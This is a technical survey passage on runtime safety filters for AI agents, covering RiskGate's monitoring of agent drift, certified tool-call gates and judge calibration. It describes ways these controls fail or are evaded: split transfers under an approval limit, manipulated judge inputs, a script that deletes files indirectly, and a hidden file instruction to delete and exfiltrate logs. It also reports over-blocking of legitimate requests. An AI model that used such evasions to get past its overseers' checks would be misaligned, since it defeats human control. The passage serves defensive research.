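In conversation, people react to a refusal as they do to any other reply. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that missing someone's distress in a reply can seem dismissive and worsen their anxiety. Their system can block a reply, ask the model for a new one or redirect the conversation. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They offer no absolute guarantee, because the system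 has to estimate people's states and because social norms are hard to put into rules.

Withholding information can be harmful too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. For policies where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Some of these might have helped people recognise a danger or find a remedy.

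### The case for plain refusal

There is still a strong case for refusal wherever $S$ is large, as it is for much office software. If doing nothing is safe in every state that breaks no rule, the constraint set is already viable, so the filter only has to predict one step ahead. It needs no learned safety value, simulator training or recovery policy, and an engineer can check its fallback by confirming that nothing happens when the agent stops.

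A guardrail that recovers can also do more harm. If someone manipulates a guardrail that can only block, it will at worst let a bad action through or block a good one. A guardrail that issues its own commands can steer a car off the road or cancel a purchase the user wanted. ReGuard's recovery policy failed in almost a fifth of its driving runs. Where a person can take over in time, stopping and reporting the problem may be safer than letting a small model choose a recovery action.

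Pandya and colleagues' experiments don't test this case, because stopping was not an option. The car could not brake, and the shopping agent had a fixed number of removals before checkout. On a real website, a guardrail that refused to check out while the total was above $50 would have prevented overspending with all eight carts, though the user would sometimes have gone without the goods.

The experiments show that refusal fails when the system keeps moving, and that adding a recovery policy to a late alarm doesn't help. A designer who wants to rely on stopping therefore has to keep the agent in states where stopping is safe. One way is to have the agent work on a copy of the data, check the result, and then put it into use in a single operation. Another is to change a rejected action only as much as necessary. *LEANGUARD* (2026) searches for an edit of the agent's command that preserves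 what the user wanted, and proves that the edited command is admissible. RiskGate, a framework for AI agents, defines the stop action as safe, which is correct only if the system stays safe when the agent stops.

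## RiskGate: viability theory applied to AI agents

RiskGate's stop action is part of a larger system that applies Aubin's definitions to AI agents. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, built the system because an agent can become unsafe without exceeding its permissions. In one of their examples, a bank requires a second approval for transfers of $5,000 or more, and an attacker gets the bank's agent to send five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. A program that checks each request separately allows all five. An agent's behaviour can also drift after a model update or a prompt change, even though nobody has touched its code.

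The Agent Viability Framework requires a system that supervises an agent to monitor the agent's behaviour continuously, forecast breaches of its limits, and respond only by adding restrictions. RiskGate is a Python library that implements the framework.

### Capacity against unobserved risk

RiskGate's central rule allows an action only if

$$\text{capacity} \geq \text{drift} + \text{bias} + \text{sequence risk} + \varepsilon,$$

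where $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The first three terms on the right make up the "unobserved risk", meaning risk that nobody can see by looking at one request. If the capacity is 0.8, the three risks are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, and the margin is 0.1, the rule allows the action because 0.8 is more than 0.45.

| Term | What it stands for | How RiskGate estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The agent's ability to act correctly | Probability that the action fits normal behaviour |
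| Drift | A change in what the agent does | Distance between recent and usual behaviour, in bits |
| Bias | Unequal treatment of groups | Difference in the share of requests blocked |
| Sequence risk | Harm that builds up over several requests | Match with a known pattern of fraud |

These estimates have no common unit. One is a probability, one is a number of bits, one is a difference between two rates, and the last is a yes or no. The paper gives no way to convert them, and the program it describes runs a series of checks instead of adding them up: a regulatory check, an emergency switch, the company's own rules and a test for drift. A separate component looks for suspicious sequences. Any check can block a request, and no later check can reverse the block. This is useful because adding a check never weakens the others, but it makes RiskGate a list of vetoes. Marín and Chaudhary call the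 rule a design principle, not a theorem.

In the bank example, the five transfers change the agent's behaviour by about 0.002 bits, far below the drift test's limit of 0.085. The sequence component stops the attack with a fixed rule against three or more transfers to one account that are each below the approval limit but together reach it. This works because the component adds past transfers to the state, just as a rule about backups needs a record of backups. The third transfer already breaks the rule, bringing the total to $14,400, but in the paper's account RiskGate blocks only the fifth, after $19,200 has left the bank.

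### The behavioural state and its three constraints

RiskGate summarises the situation in a "behavioural state". This is a list of statistics: the recent frequencies of transaction outcomes and tool calls, how far each has drifted, the largest gap in block rates between groups, a stability score and the current limits. The system counts as viable while three margins are positive:

$$d_1 = \min_i \frac{\tau_i - D_i}{\tau_i}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{0.25 - \delta}{0.25}, \qquad d_3 = \frac{3 - \sigma}{3}.$$

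Each margin is the unused share of a limit, so it is 1 when nothing is wrong, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it.

The first margin measures drift. $D_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between recent and usual behaviour, calculated separately for transactions and tool calls, and $\tau_i$ is the limit for each. Suppose 70% of an agent's tool calls are normally balance queries, 20% are transfers and 10% are account changes. If the recent mix is 60%, 30% and 10%, the divergence is 0.042 bits, about half of a limit of 0.085. If the mix is 50%, 40% and 10%, the divergence is 0.157 bits and the margin is −0.85. RiskGate sets each limit by simulating 5,000 samples of normal behaviour and choosing the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed.

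The second margin compares the gap in block rates, $\delta$, with a limit of 25 percentage points. The third uses $\sigma$, which measures how erratic RiskGate's program for learning drift limits has become. Both margins describe the supervisor more than the agent.

The refusal rule needs a state that determines what happens next, and the behavioural state doesn't. Suppose an agent that often deletes files proposes to delete a company's only customer database. One more deletion in a window of 200 tool calls changes the frequencies by at most half a percentage point, so the action passes the drift test. RiskGate would stop the agent only if someone had written a rule about that database. Conversely, once the divergence exceeds its limit, the drift test blocks whatever the agent proposes, including an action that would repair the damage.

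The paper's "viability space", the set of states with three positive margins, is a constraint set. Finding its kernel would require a model of how the statistics change, and Marín and Chaudhary leave that choice to later work. The kernel can be much smaller than the constraint set. Suppose drift adds 0.01 bits a week, and a stricter limit takes five weeks to affect the agent's behaviour. An agent at 0.04 bits has used less than half of its limit of 0.085, and RiskGate classifies it as well inside the safe region. But even if someone tightens the limit immediately, the agent will reach 0.09 bits before the change has any effect. If nobody has yet tightened the limit, the kernel contains only states up to 0.035 bits.

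### One index for three constraints

RiskGate combines the margins into a *viability index*:

$$I = 0.5\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.2\,d_3,$$

after replacing any margin below −1 with −1. The index runs from −1 to 1, and the paper interprets a positive value as healthy.

Suppose the margins are −0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The index is then

$$0.5 \times (-0.1) + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.40,$$

although the agent has already broken the drift constraint. The two good margins hide the bad one.

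RiskGate has a separate check that catches this. It assigns each constraint to the "interior", "boundary" or "exterior" region, and the whole system takes the worst region assigned to any constraint. A margin of −0.1 is in the exterior, so the system is too, whatever the value of the index.

This check is essential because a single failure, however severe, cannot make the index negative if the other two margins are at their maximum. Drift alone can bring the index no lower than 0, bias alone no lower than 0.4, and instability alone no lower than 0.6. RiskGate tightens its limits when the index falls below 0.3, so neither bias nor instability could trigger that response alone.

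*Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026), a conceptual proposal for supervising agents, avoids the problem by keeping definite violations out of the weighted score. A broken safety rule or an outdated source triggers its own response, because good results elsewhere don't offset it. The same reasoning applies to the braking car, since a wide gap to the lorry behind doesn't compensate for hitting the wall.

### A forecast that comes late

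RiskGate also forecasts when the system will leave the safe region. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and calculates when the line will reach zero:

$$t^* = -\frac{I}{b},$$

where $b$ is the slope of the line. If the index is 0.40 and falls by 0.01 a step, the forecast is 40 more steps. With the margins of −0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the correct answer is zero, because the system is already outside.

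Marín and Chaudhary present this number as an estimate of Aubin's *exit function*, which gives the first time at which a trajectory leaves the constraint set. Their argument is short. If all three margins are positive, so is their weighted average. The index therefore can't reach zero before one of the margins does, which means that

$$\text{time until the index reaches zero} \ \geq\ \text{time until a constraint breaks}.$$

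The inequality is correct, but it makes the index's crossing time an upper bound on the time left. The warning therefore errs late, when a safe warning would err early, although the paper calls the bound conservative and describes the gap as erring in the direction of safety.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent handles 500 loan applications. The share of a minority group's requests that RiskGate blocks rises steadily from 12% to 38%, while the share for everyone else stays at 12%. After 300 applications, the margins are 0.96, 0.38 and 0.83. The index is 0.76 and falls by about 0.0006 per application, which gives a forecast of 1,219 more applications, but the fairness constraint breaks after another 181. The index is still 0.63 at the end of the run.

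Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this weakness and suggest forecasting each margin separately. Taking the earliest of the three forecasts would remove the delay caused by averaging. The result would still be a straight-line extrapolation, which is too optimistic when behaviour deteriorates faster and faster. It is too pessimistic when RiskGate tightens a limit, because the index drops at once.

Even a perfect forecast of the exit time would not show whether anyone can prevent the exit. A car 45 metres from a wall at 20 m/s would reach it in 2.25 seconds without braking, but it can stop in 40 metres. A car 60 metres away at 25 m/s has more time, 2.4 seconds, but it will crash because it needs 62.5 metres to stop. A useful warning has to compare the time left with the time a correction takes. RiskGate could approximate this by setting its alarm threshold, the critical value of $t^*$, to the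 longest time a correction takes, if someone had measured it.

### Tightening the limits

RiskGate's Autopilot component responds to these signals. It acts if the index is below 0.3, the forecast is shorter than the critical value, or any constraint is in the exterior. It can lower the limits on drift, bias and instability, leave them unchanged, or stop the agent, but it can never raise the limits. If a constraint is at its edge and its limit is already at the lowest permitted setting, the Autopilot stops the agent.

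The rule is one-way because an attacker might otherwise trick the system into relaxing its limits. Raising a drift limit makes the margin look better even though the agent behaves as badly as before. The drawback is that the Autopilot can't loosen a limit it has made too strict, so a person has to restore it. According to the paper, the program that learns drift limits can also loosen them, though more slowly. This weakens the argument, because an attacker who could influence what the program learns might still get the limits raised.

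In viability theory, the constraints are usually given and the controller looks for actions that satisfy them. The Autopilot's actions change the constraints. Suppose the divergence is 0.06 bits and the limit is 0.085, so the margin is 0.29. If the Autopilot lowers the limit to 0.05, the margin becomes −0.2. The agent is now outside the safe set even though it has done nothing new, as the car could be if the wall were moved closer.

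Being outside is also one of the conditions that make the Autopilot tighten, so it may keep lowering the limit until it reaches the lowest setting and stops the agent. A lower limit could interrupt this indirectly by making RiskGate block more requests, which may push the agent's behaviour back towards normal. Marín and Chaudhary expect this to happen, but more blocks could also increase the measured drift, because one of the two drift measurements covers transaction outcomes, which may include blocked requests.

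The RiskGate paper describes the Autopilot's options as an example of Aubin's regulation map, which includes only actions that keep the system in the viability kernel. But in every state, the Autopilot's options include leaving the limits unchanged, even when the agent is about to cross one.

### Counting stopped states as safe

The paper's main theorem states that the Autopilot always has a viable course. The proof expands the safe set to include every state in which the Autopilot has stopped the agent. The Autopilot can always stop the agent, so the system can always move to a state that counts as safe and remain there.

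The theorem is true because of how the enlarged set is defined. The same method would prove that no car ever needs to hit a wall, if every state in which the driver has pressed the brake counted as safe. A car 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s would count as safe once the driver braked, even though it would still hit the wall. Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak". It shows that the Autopilot always has an option, but they say it doesn't show that the system can stay within the original three constraints. They also don't model what happens after the stop, when a person takes over.

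The theorem would guarantee safety only if the system stayed safe without the agent. Stopping an agent that manages a bank's payments could leave wages unpaid, and none of RiskGate's three margins would reflect that harm.

The stronger result, staying within the constraints without stopping, would require tightening to be able to reduce drift at least as fast as outside influences increase it. Marín and Chaudhary assume a condition of this kind and leave testing it to later work.

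Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, show what a calculation of the kernel looks like for agents built on large AI models. Their model has a finite number of states. For each one, it lists what the agent might propose, how a supervising program can respond and which disturbances may follow. The responses can include accepting the proposal, rewriting it, delaying it or aborting it. The process of elimination that found the battery robot's kernel then finds the largest set $V$ in which, for every state $x$,

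$$\forall \text{ proposals } a,\ \ \exists \text{ a response } u,\ \ \forall \text{ disturbances } w: \quad f(x,a,u,w) \in V.$$

The supervisor chooses after seeing the proposal but before knowing the disturbance. Zhong and Zhu point out that a supervisor can satisfy this condition by stalling forever. They therefore certify separately that the agent will finish its task within a fixed number of steps. RiskGate's theorem doesn't include a guarantee that the task will be finished, so a supervisor that immediately stopped every agent would satisfy it.

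They also prove that leaving history out of the state can make a safe system impossible to certify. Suppose an agent proposes to repeat a payment, and the supervisor can only allow or block it. If the first attempt failed and the bill is due today, the supervisor must allow the payment. If the first attempt succeeded, it must block the payment to avoid paying twice. A supervisor that can't tell which happened has no safe response. RiskGate's behavioural state merges histories in this way, since a failed payment and a successful one can leave nearly the same frequencies.

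### What the threshold learner optimises

RiskGate doesn't leave its drift limits fixed between interventions. A learning program tries out seven or eight settings for each type of activity and customer, and gradually favours the ones that earn the most reward. The rewards are:

| | RiskGate blocks it | RiskGate allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +1.5 | −1 |
| Legitimate request | −2 | +0.5 |

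The rewards deduct 2 points for a false block and only 1 for a missed anomaly, which contradicts Marín and Chaudhary's stated aim of overestimating risk and accepting some false alarms. Yet they cite these same rewards as an expression of that aim. They also argue that missed fraud costs a bank far more than a blocked legitimate transfer.

The effect depends on all four numbers. If a request is harmful with probability $p$, blocking it earns $1.5p - 2(1-p)$ on average and allowing it earns $-p + 0.5(1-p)$, so blocking earns more only if $p$ is above one half. Either mistake earns 2.5 points less than the right decision, which makes the two mistakes equally bad. By this standard, a request with a 40% chance of being fraudulent should go through. If a missed fraud were ten times as bad as a false block, the right cut-off would be about 9%. The program sets limits rather than deciding on single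 requests, but the same trade-off determines which limit earns the most.

The rewards matter again in the loan example, where RiskGate blocks 27.6% of requests from the minority group and 12% of the others after 300 applications. The Autopilot intervenes because this gap has passed a target the company fixed in advance, not because of the index or the forecast. It raises the penalty for false blocks relative to the penalty for missed anomalies.

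This encourages the program to block less, though the paper describes it as tightening. If the penalty for a false block rose from 2 to 4, blocking would be worthwhile only for requests with more than a 64% probability of being harmful. Blocking fewer minority applicants is a sensible way to close the gap, but it is a relaxation, which the framework forbids. A supervisor that could only add restrictions would have to close the gap by blocking more of the other applicants.

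### Viability theory or statistical monitoring?

RiskGate takes its definitions of the kernel, the regulation map and the exit function from viability theory, along with the useful practice of asking how close a system is to its limits and how soon it will reach them. Its methods for detecting problems are standard statistics and would work the same way without viability theory.

Some of this monitoring is careful. RiskGate tests whether a difference in block rates could be due to chance. Testing five groups at a 5% error rate each would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time if the tests were independent, so the paper lowers the rate to 1% per group. Similar requests also tend to arrive together, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. An optional correction for this counts 300 requests as 100 if the correlation between neighbouring requests is 0.5.

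Unlike a rule that checks only single requests, such tests can detect that an agent has changed. But a statistical alarm doesn't guarantee, as the refusal rule does, that a given action leaves a safe way to continue. RiskGate would need a model of what each action does and how the agent responds to restrictions. One could then use viability theory to work out which alarms come early enough.

### No test results so far

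Marín and Chaudhary report no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons with other systems. Their transfer and loan examples are calculations with assumed numbers. In the loan example, the Autopilot acts 108 applications before the gap would become statistically significant, but this lead depends on how fast the gap grows and where the company sets its target.

The closest thing to an evaluation is a table that rates how well RiskGate's design would cover eleven failures of real agents, collected by Shapira and colleagues in *Agents of Chaos*. It rates coverage as high for two cases (an agent that exhausted its resources and a denial of service), partial for eight and low for one. The low one involved several agents working together, and RiskGate watches each agent separately. The paper's conclusion also mentions an 81.5% reduction in drift, but that figure comes from Rath's simulations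 of other countermeasures, as the paper notes elsewhere.

The planned next step was to measure RiskGate's performance on artificial data and compare it with simpler systems, such as the policy engine OPA, which checks each request against fixed rules. No such test seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, object that the framework relies on estimated bounds on risk and doesn't trace the risk to its sources, but they don't test it. Wetzk cites it without testing it either.

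*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) shows that tests of this kind are feasible. It compares a different supervisor for company agents with OPA, Cedar (an engine similar to OPA) and a language model on 150 cases based on regulations. It reports wrongly allowed requests separately from legitimate ones sent for unnecessary review. The same two numbers for RiskGate would show which kind of mistake its learned limits cause more often.

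## Certified gates on an agent's tool calls

RiskGate has no model of what each action does. For an agent that acts through *tool calls*, such a model can be quite small. A tool call is a structured request to a program, for example to make a payment, read a file or delete a folder. The agent proposes one call at a time, and a *gate* passes or blocks each call before it takes effect. A gate is a safety filter, and its fallback is usually to do nothing or hand the task to a person.

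### A spending limit that needs memory

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies which rules a gate can enforce exactly. One of the examples is a daily limit on payments to each recipient. Suppose the limit is $500. The gate passes a payment of $v$ dollars to recipient $k$ on day $w$ if

$$s_{k,w} + v \leq 500,$$

where $s_{k,w}$ is the total that the agent has already paid that recipient that day. If the payment passes, the gate adds $v$ to the total.

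| Proposed payment | Already paid to recipient that day | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to Ana | $0 | $300 | Pass |
| $300 to Ben | $0 | $300 | Pass |
| $250 to Ana | $300 | $550 | Block |
| $200 to Ana | $300 | $500 | Pass |
| $250 to Ana, next day | $0 | $250 | Pass |

Each payment is below $500, so the state has to include the totals, as it did for the five bank transfers in RiskGate's example. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied it could label today's payment as tomorrow's.

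A blocked payment leaves every total unchanged, so the gate only has to look one call ahead.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate enforces a rule exactly if no violation ever takes effect and the gate never interferes with a sequence of calls that obeys the rule. Ray proves that this is possible only for *safety properties*, rules for which every violation becomes final at a specific call. The gate's memory must also be sufficient to distinguish histories that have obeyed the rule so far from those that have not. If both conditions hold, the gate can enforce the rule by tracking the history and blocking any call that would complete a violation.

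The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it. Adding a deadline to the rule solves the problem. For example, if the rule allows at most ten other calls between a payment and its confirmation, the gate can block an eleventh.

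The theorem assumes that blocking a call has no effect of its own, so it doesn't cover a rule such as "pay the wages by Friday", which a gate can break by blocking the payment.

A designer may also want to check a set of rules in advance, for example to see whether it could ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and compared with zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so a designer could write a rule that blocks a call exactly when a given program halts, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program halts. The gate can still enforce such a rule call by call.

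Spending limits avoid this difficulty because the totals only rise and the gate compares them only with fixed amounts. Once a total exceeds $500, its exact value no longer matters, which leaves finitely many cases. Each recipient's total follows the same rule independently, so checking one recipient is enough. The memory needed for the check grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although the check may take a long time. If refunds reduced the totals, Ray's proof would not cover the rule.

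### When a task has duties as well as limits

Suppose an agent has $1,000 to spend and must pay a $700 invoice before it finishes. A $400 purchase is within the budget, but it leaves only $600, which is too little for the invoice. To catch this, a gate has to check whether the agent could still complete the task after the call.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for an agent's tool calls. A language model first translates a company's manual into formal rules. A program then treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines the results, and it marks every call that immediately breaks a rule or makes a later breach unavoidable. In one example, an agent booking a business trip must check the distance first, may not book a flight of less than 500 km, and may not finish without a confirmed booking.

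This look-ahead covers the order of the calls. A separate solver checks their arguments, such as amounts and destinations, one call at a time, so the gate might still allow the $400 purchase. The translation of the manual into formal rules can also be wrong. Anand and colleagues test the rules against examples generated from the manual, but acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the rules correct.

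### From logs to a bound on risk

Tool calls can also fail or have unexpected results. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses an agent's logs to bound the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm during a task of limited length.

They begin by replacing the agent's whole transcript with a few yes-or-no facts. In their file-system test, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. These four facts give 16 states. The agent can make six kinds of call: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. For each of the 96 pairs of state and call, an engineer lists the states that could follow.

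The method relies on four assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current state and the call.
- Harm is permanent.
- Halting is always possible and safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call.

The assumption about halting is false for a system that needs the agent to keep working, and RiskGate's theorem has the same weakness.

The logs show how often each possible state followed. To allow for sampling error, Baheri and Wei calculate a radius for each pair:

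$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{(2^k - 2)R}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged examples, $k$ the number of possible next states, $R$ the number of pairs with an uncertain result, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bounds fail. The true probabilities may differ from the logged frequencies by up to $\beta$ in total, so the true probability of harm may exceed its logged frequency by up to $\beta/2$. With two possible next states, 80 uncertain pairs, $\delta = 5\%$ and 4,000 examples, $\beta/2$ is 3.2 percentage points. If a call could cause harm but never did so in 4,000 logged uses, the upper bound on its probability of harm is still 3.2%.

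The designer has to fix $n$ before looking at the logs, and the method uses only the first $n$ examples of each pair. Otherwise the sample size could depend on the results, for instance if the logging agent gave up on a tool after its first failure. If the logs contain fewer than $n$ examples of a pair, the method allows any probabilities for the listed results. An untried call therefore counts as certain to cause harm if harm is one of its listed results.

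The risk of harm within $k$ calls then has the bound

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $k$ now counts the remaining calls, $D(s)$ contains the calls that the filter permits in state $s$, and $C(s,a)$ contains the probabilities that the logs allow. The value is always 1 for harmful states and 0 for the halted state. All other states start at 0 when no calls remain.

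The certificate covers every agent because of the first maximum. Whether an agent chooses its calls at random, based on the whole conversation, or to cause harm, its next call is still in $D(s)$, so its risk can't exceed that of the worst permitted call. A company can therefore replace the language model without recalculating the bound, as long as the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

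### Choosing which calls to forbid

Forbidding everything except HALT reduces the risk to zero, but the agent then achieves nothing. Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting every call, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound is within the risk budget. It favors removals that reduce the risk a lot and would rarely affect a competent agent, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. The algorithm is meant to find the least restrictive filter but may not succeed. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves for a related model that its filter admits exactly the safe policies.

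Baheri and Wei can use the same logs to choose the filter and to certify it, because their error bounds hold for all pairs at once, whichever calls the filter forbids. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues learn a set in which a controller can stay for $N$ steps with a chosen probability. But their error bound holds only for a set fixed in advance, so they certify the learned set with fresh data.

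Baheri and Wei first tested their filter on a seven-by-seven grid for which they knew the true probabilities. An agent had to get around a block of harmful cells, and its moves slipped 16% of the time. The allowed risk was 10% over 16 moves. With 12,000 logged episodes, the filter certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified one. However, the filter was cautious, forbidding 50.5% of cell-move pairs when it would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used all the logged examples.

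### Five filters and seven agents

In the file-system test, the agent had to make an authorised change to a protected directory within ten calls. It could cause harm by gaining write access without confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that did neither. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs, with a risk budget of 5%:

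| Filter | Certified risk | Harm caused by an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Forbids pairs logged fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logging agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The competent agent succeeded 99% of the time with every filter, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the two filters that fail. The filter that relied on the logged frequencies gave the harmful routes a probability of zero because nobody had taken them.

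The grid is the better test of the statistics, because the certified risk of zero here suggests that Baheri and Wei's filter blocked every route to harm on the engineer's lists. If so, the estimated probabilities did not affect the certificate, and the filter did the same job as one based on a guaranteed kernel.

Six other agents then ran behind the same filter, which was not refitted. They were open-weight Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. These six and the scripted agent each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. When the filter blocked a call, the agent could try again, but the fourth refusal in a row ended the task. The table shows five of the seven agents.

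| Agent | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter | Blocked per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5B, not random | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3B, not random | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B, not random | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 7B, random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

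None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm. The 3B model became more successful because refusals corrected the order of its steps. It had been changing permissions before getting confirmation, and after a refusal it went back for the confirmation. The 1.5B model always began with a forbidden call and never recovered.

These models are small and old. The certificate doesn't depend on an agent's ability, but a stronger agent might find actions that the engineer's description leaves out. For example, if it can write a script that another permitted call runs, it can delete files without proposing a deletion.

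### A bounded task and "forever"

The viability kernel requires safety forever, whereas this certificate covers a fixed number of calls. The difference is large because small risks add up. If every call has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, the risk is 4.9% over ten calls and 99.3% over a thousand.

Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) prove in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* that, under a technical condition, a controller can have a fixed positive chance of keeping a system in a set forever only if the set contains a smaller one in which it can keep the system with certainty. In one of their examples, a heating system has at least a 98% chance of keeping a room between 23 and 28 °C for 50 minutes. The random disturbances have no upper limit, so the heating system cannot keep the room within any temperature range with certainty, and the temperature will eventually leave this one.

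In Baheri and Wei's model, only the halted state is certain to be safe. Since the agent can halt from anywhere, the viability kernel contains every state in which no harm has yet occurred. The strict refusal rule would forbid every call that could cause harm immediately, however unlikely the harm, but no other calls. A risk budget can permit such a call if the total risk over the task stays low enough.

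The budget applies to one task, and a company may run thousands. With a 5% risk per task, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in 100 independent tasks could reach 99.4%. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 tasks requires a budget of 0.001% per task. To shrink the error allowance in the earlier example from 3.2 percentage points to 0.001, the method would need about 40 billion logged examples of each pair. A statistical bound designed for rare events would need only about 740,000 examples without any harm, which is still a lot for one kind of call. For very low budgets, forbidding every call that has harm on its list of possible results is more practical.

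### A fact left out of the state

Suppose the engineer forgets to record whether the agent has confirmation. Writing to the protected directory is harmful only without confirmation, but the two situations now count as the same state. The agent that produced the logs always got confirmation first, so all 4,000 logged writes were harmless. If a write ends the task, the method certifies a risk of about 3%, which is within the 5% budget, even though a new agent that writes without confirmation causes harm every time.

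More logs from the same agent would make this worse, because the certified risk would fall while the true risk stayed at 100%. The same failure occurs if the description of a call omits an argument that matters, such as which folder a deletion applies to.

Baheri and Wei calculate how much a smaller omission can raise the bound on the risk. If the unrecorded history can change the probabilities of the next state by at most $\eta$ in total, the bound over $T$ calls rises by at most $T\eta/2$. With ten calls and $\eta = 0.02$, that is ten percentage points. In the example with the forgotten confirmation, $\eta$ is 2, the largest possible value, so the bound gives no information about the risk.

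They also propose a test for omitted facts, which checks whether the next state depends on the previous one once the current state and call are known. With all four facts recorded, the test found no such dependence in any of the 15 pairs with enough data. After they removed the confirmation fact, it found dependence in four of seven. The test can detect only differences that appear in the logs, so if every logged write came after confirmation, it could not show that unconfirmed writes are harmful.

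### What calibration on past data certifies

Some rules depend on facts that no program can look up, such as whether an email contains private information. A gate that enforces such a rule needs a *judge*, usually a language model, that scores how likely each call is to break the rule. The gate blocks calls that score above a threshold.

Ray shows how to set the threshold from past violations. If a task has at most $H$ calls and the designer accepts a risk of $\delta$ per task, the judge may miss at most a fraction $\delta/H$ of violations on average. The guarantee requires past and future violations to be statistically interchangeable. It averages over possible sets of past violations, so a threshold set from one particular set can miss more. It does not limit how many harmless calls the gate blocks.

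With too few past violations to learn from, the only threshold that meets the target is one that blocks everything. To limit the risk to 5% over ten calls, the method needs at least 199 past violations before it can let any call through. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. At a target of 5% for a single decision, the gates based on all 23 judges blocked everything. At 10%, the gate based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

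The guarantee can also fail if someone manipulates the text that the judge reads. This doesn't affect the spending limit, because its gate checks the recipient and amount directly.

### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

An agent may respond to a refusal by stopping, trying again or doing something else. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a first refusal, one system ends safely and the other may propose a new violation. Logs recorded without a gate would be the same for both, so we can't tell from them how much a gate would have to block to keep the agent safe.

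Ray then ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo, with 949 episodes for each version of the gate. The gates used judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

In a second run, Ray compared 389 matching episodes with and without each gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes led the agent into a different attack. Some of these cases may be due to chance, though, because the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs on the same tasks.

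Baheri and Wei's certificate remains valid when an agent reacts to refusals, because it assumes the worst sequence of permitted calls. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent will get anything done. Anand and colleagues found that agents often retry a blocked call repeatedly, so their gate also names the rule that blocked it and suggests a call that would make progress. They measured the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded and followed the manual. In a banking test, that share rose from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1 and from 82% to 90% for Qwen3.6. In a retail test, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error.

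## Can a safe set for a powerful AI be written down?

The gates on tool calls enforce rules that a company or an engineer has already chosen, such as a spending limit or a ban on unconfirmed deletions. Viability theory also takes the constraint set as given and provides no method for choosing it. Choosing the set is much harder when an AI could run factories, laboratories or power grids, because the AI could cause harm in ways that nobody has thought to forbid.

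To make the choice of a safe set manageable, the software engineer David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) suggested in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) that a limited set of constraints could rule out catastrophe without describing everything people value. He calls this the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, where "deontic" means "concerning duties and prohibitions".

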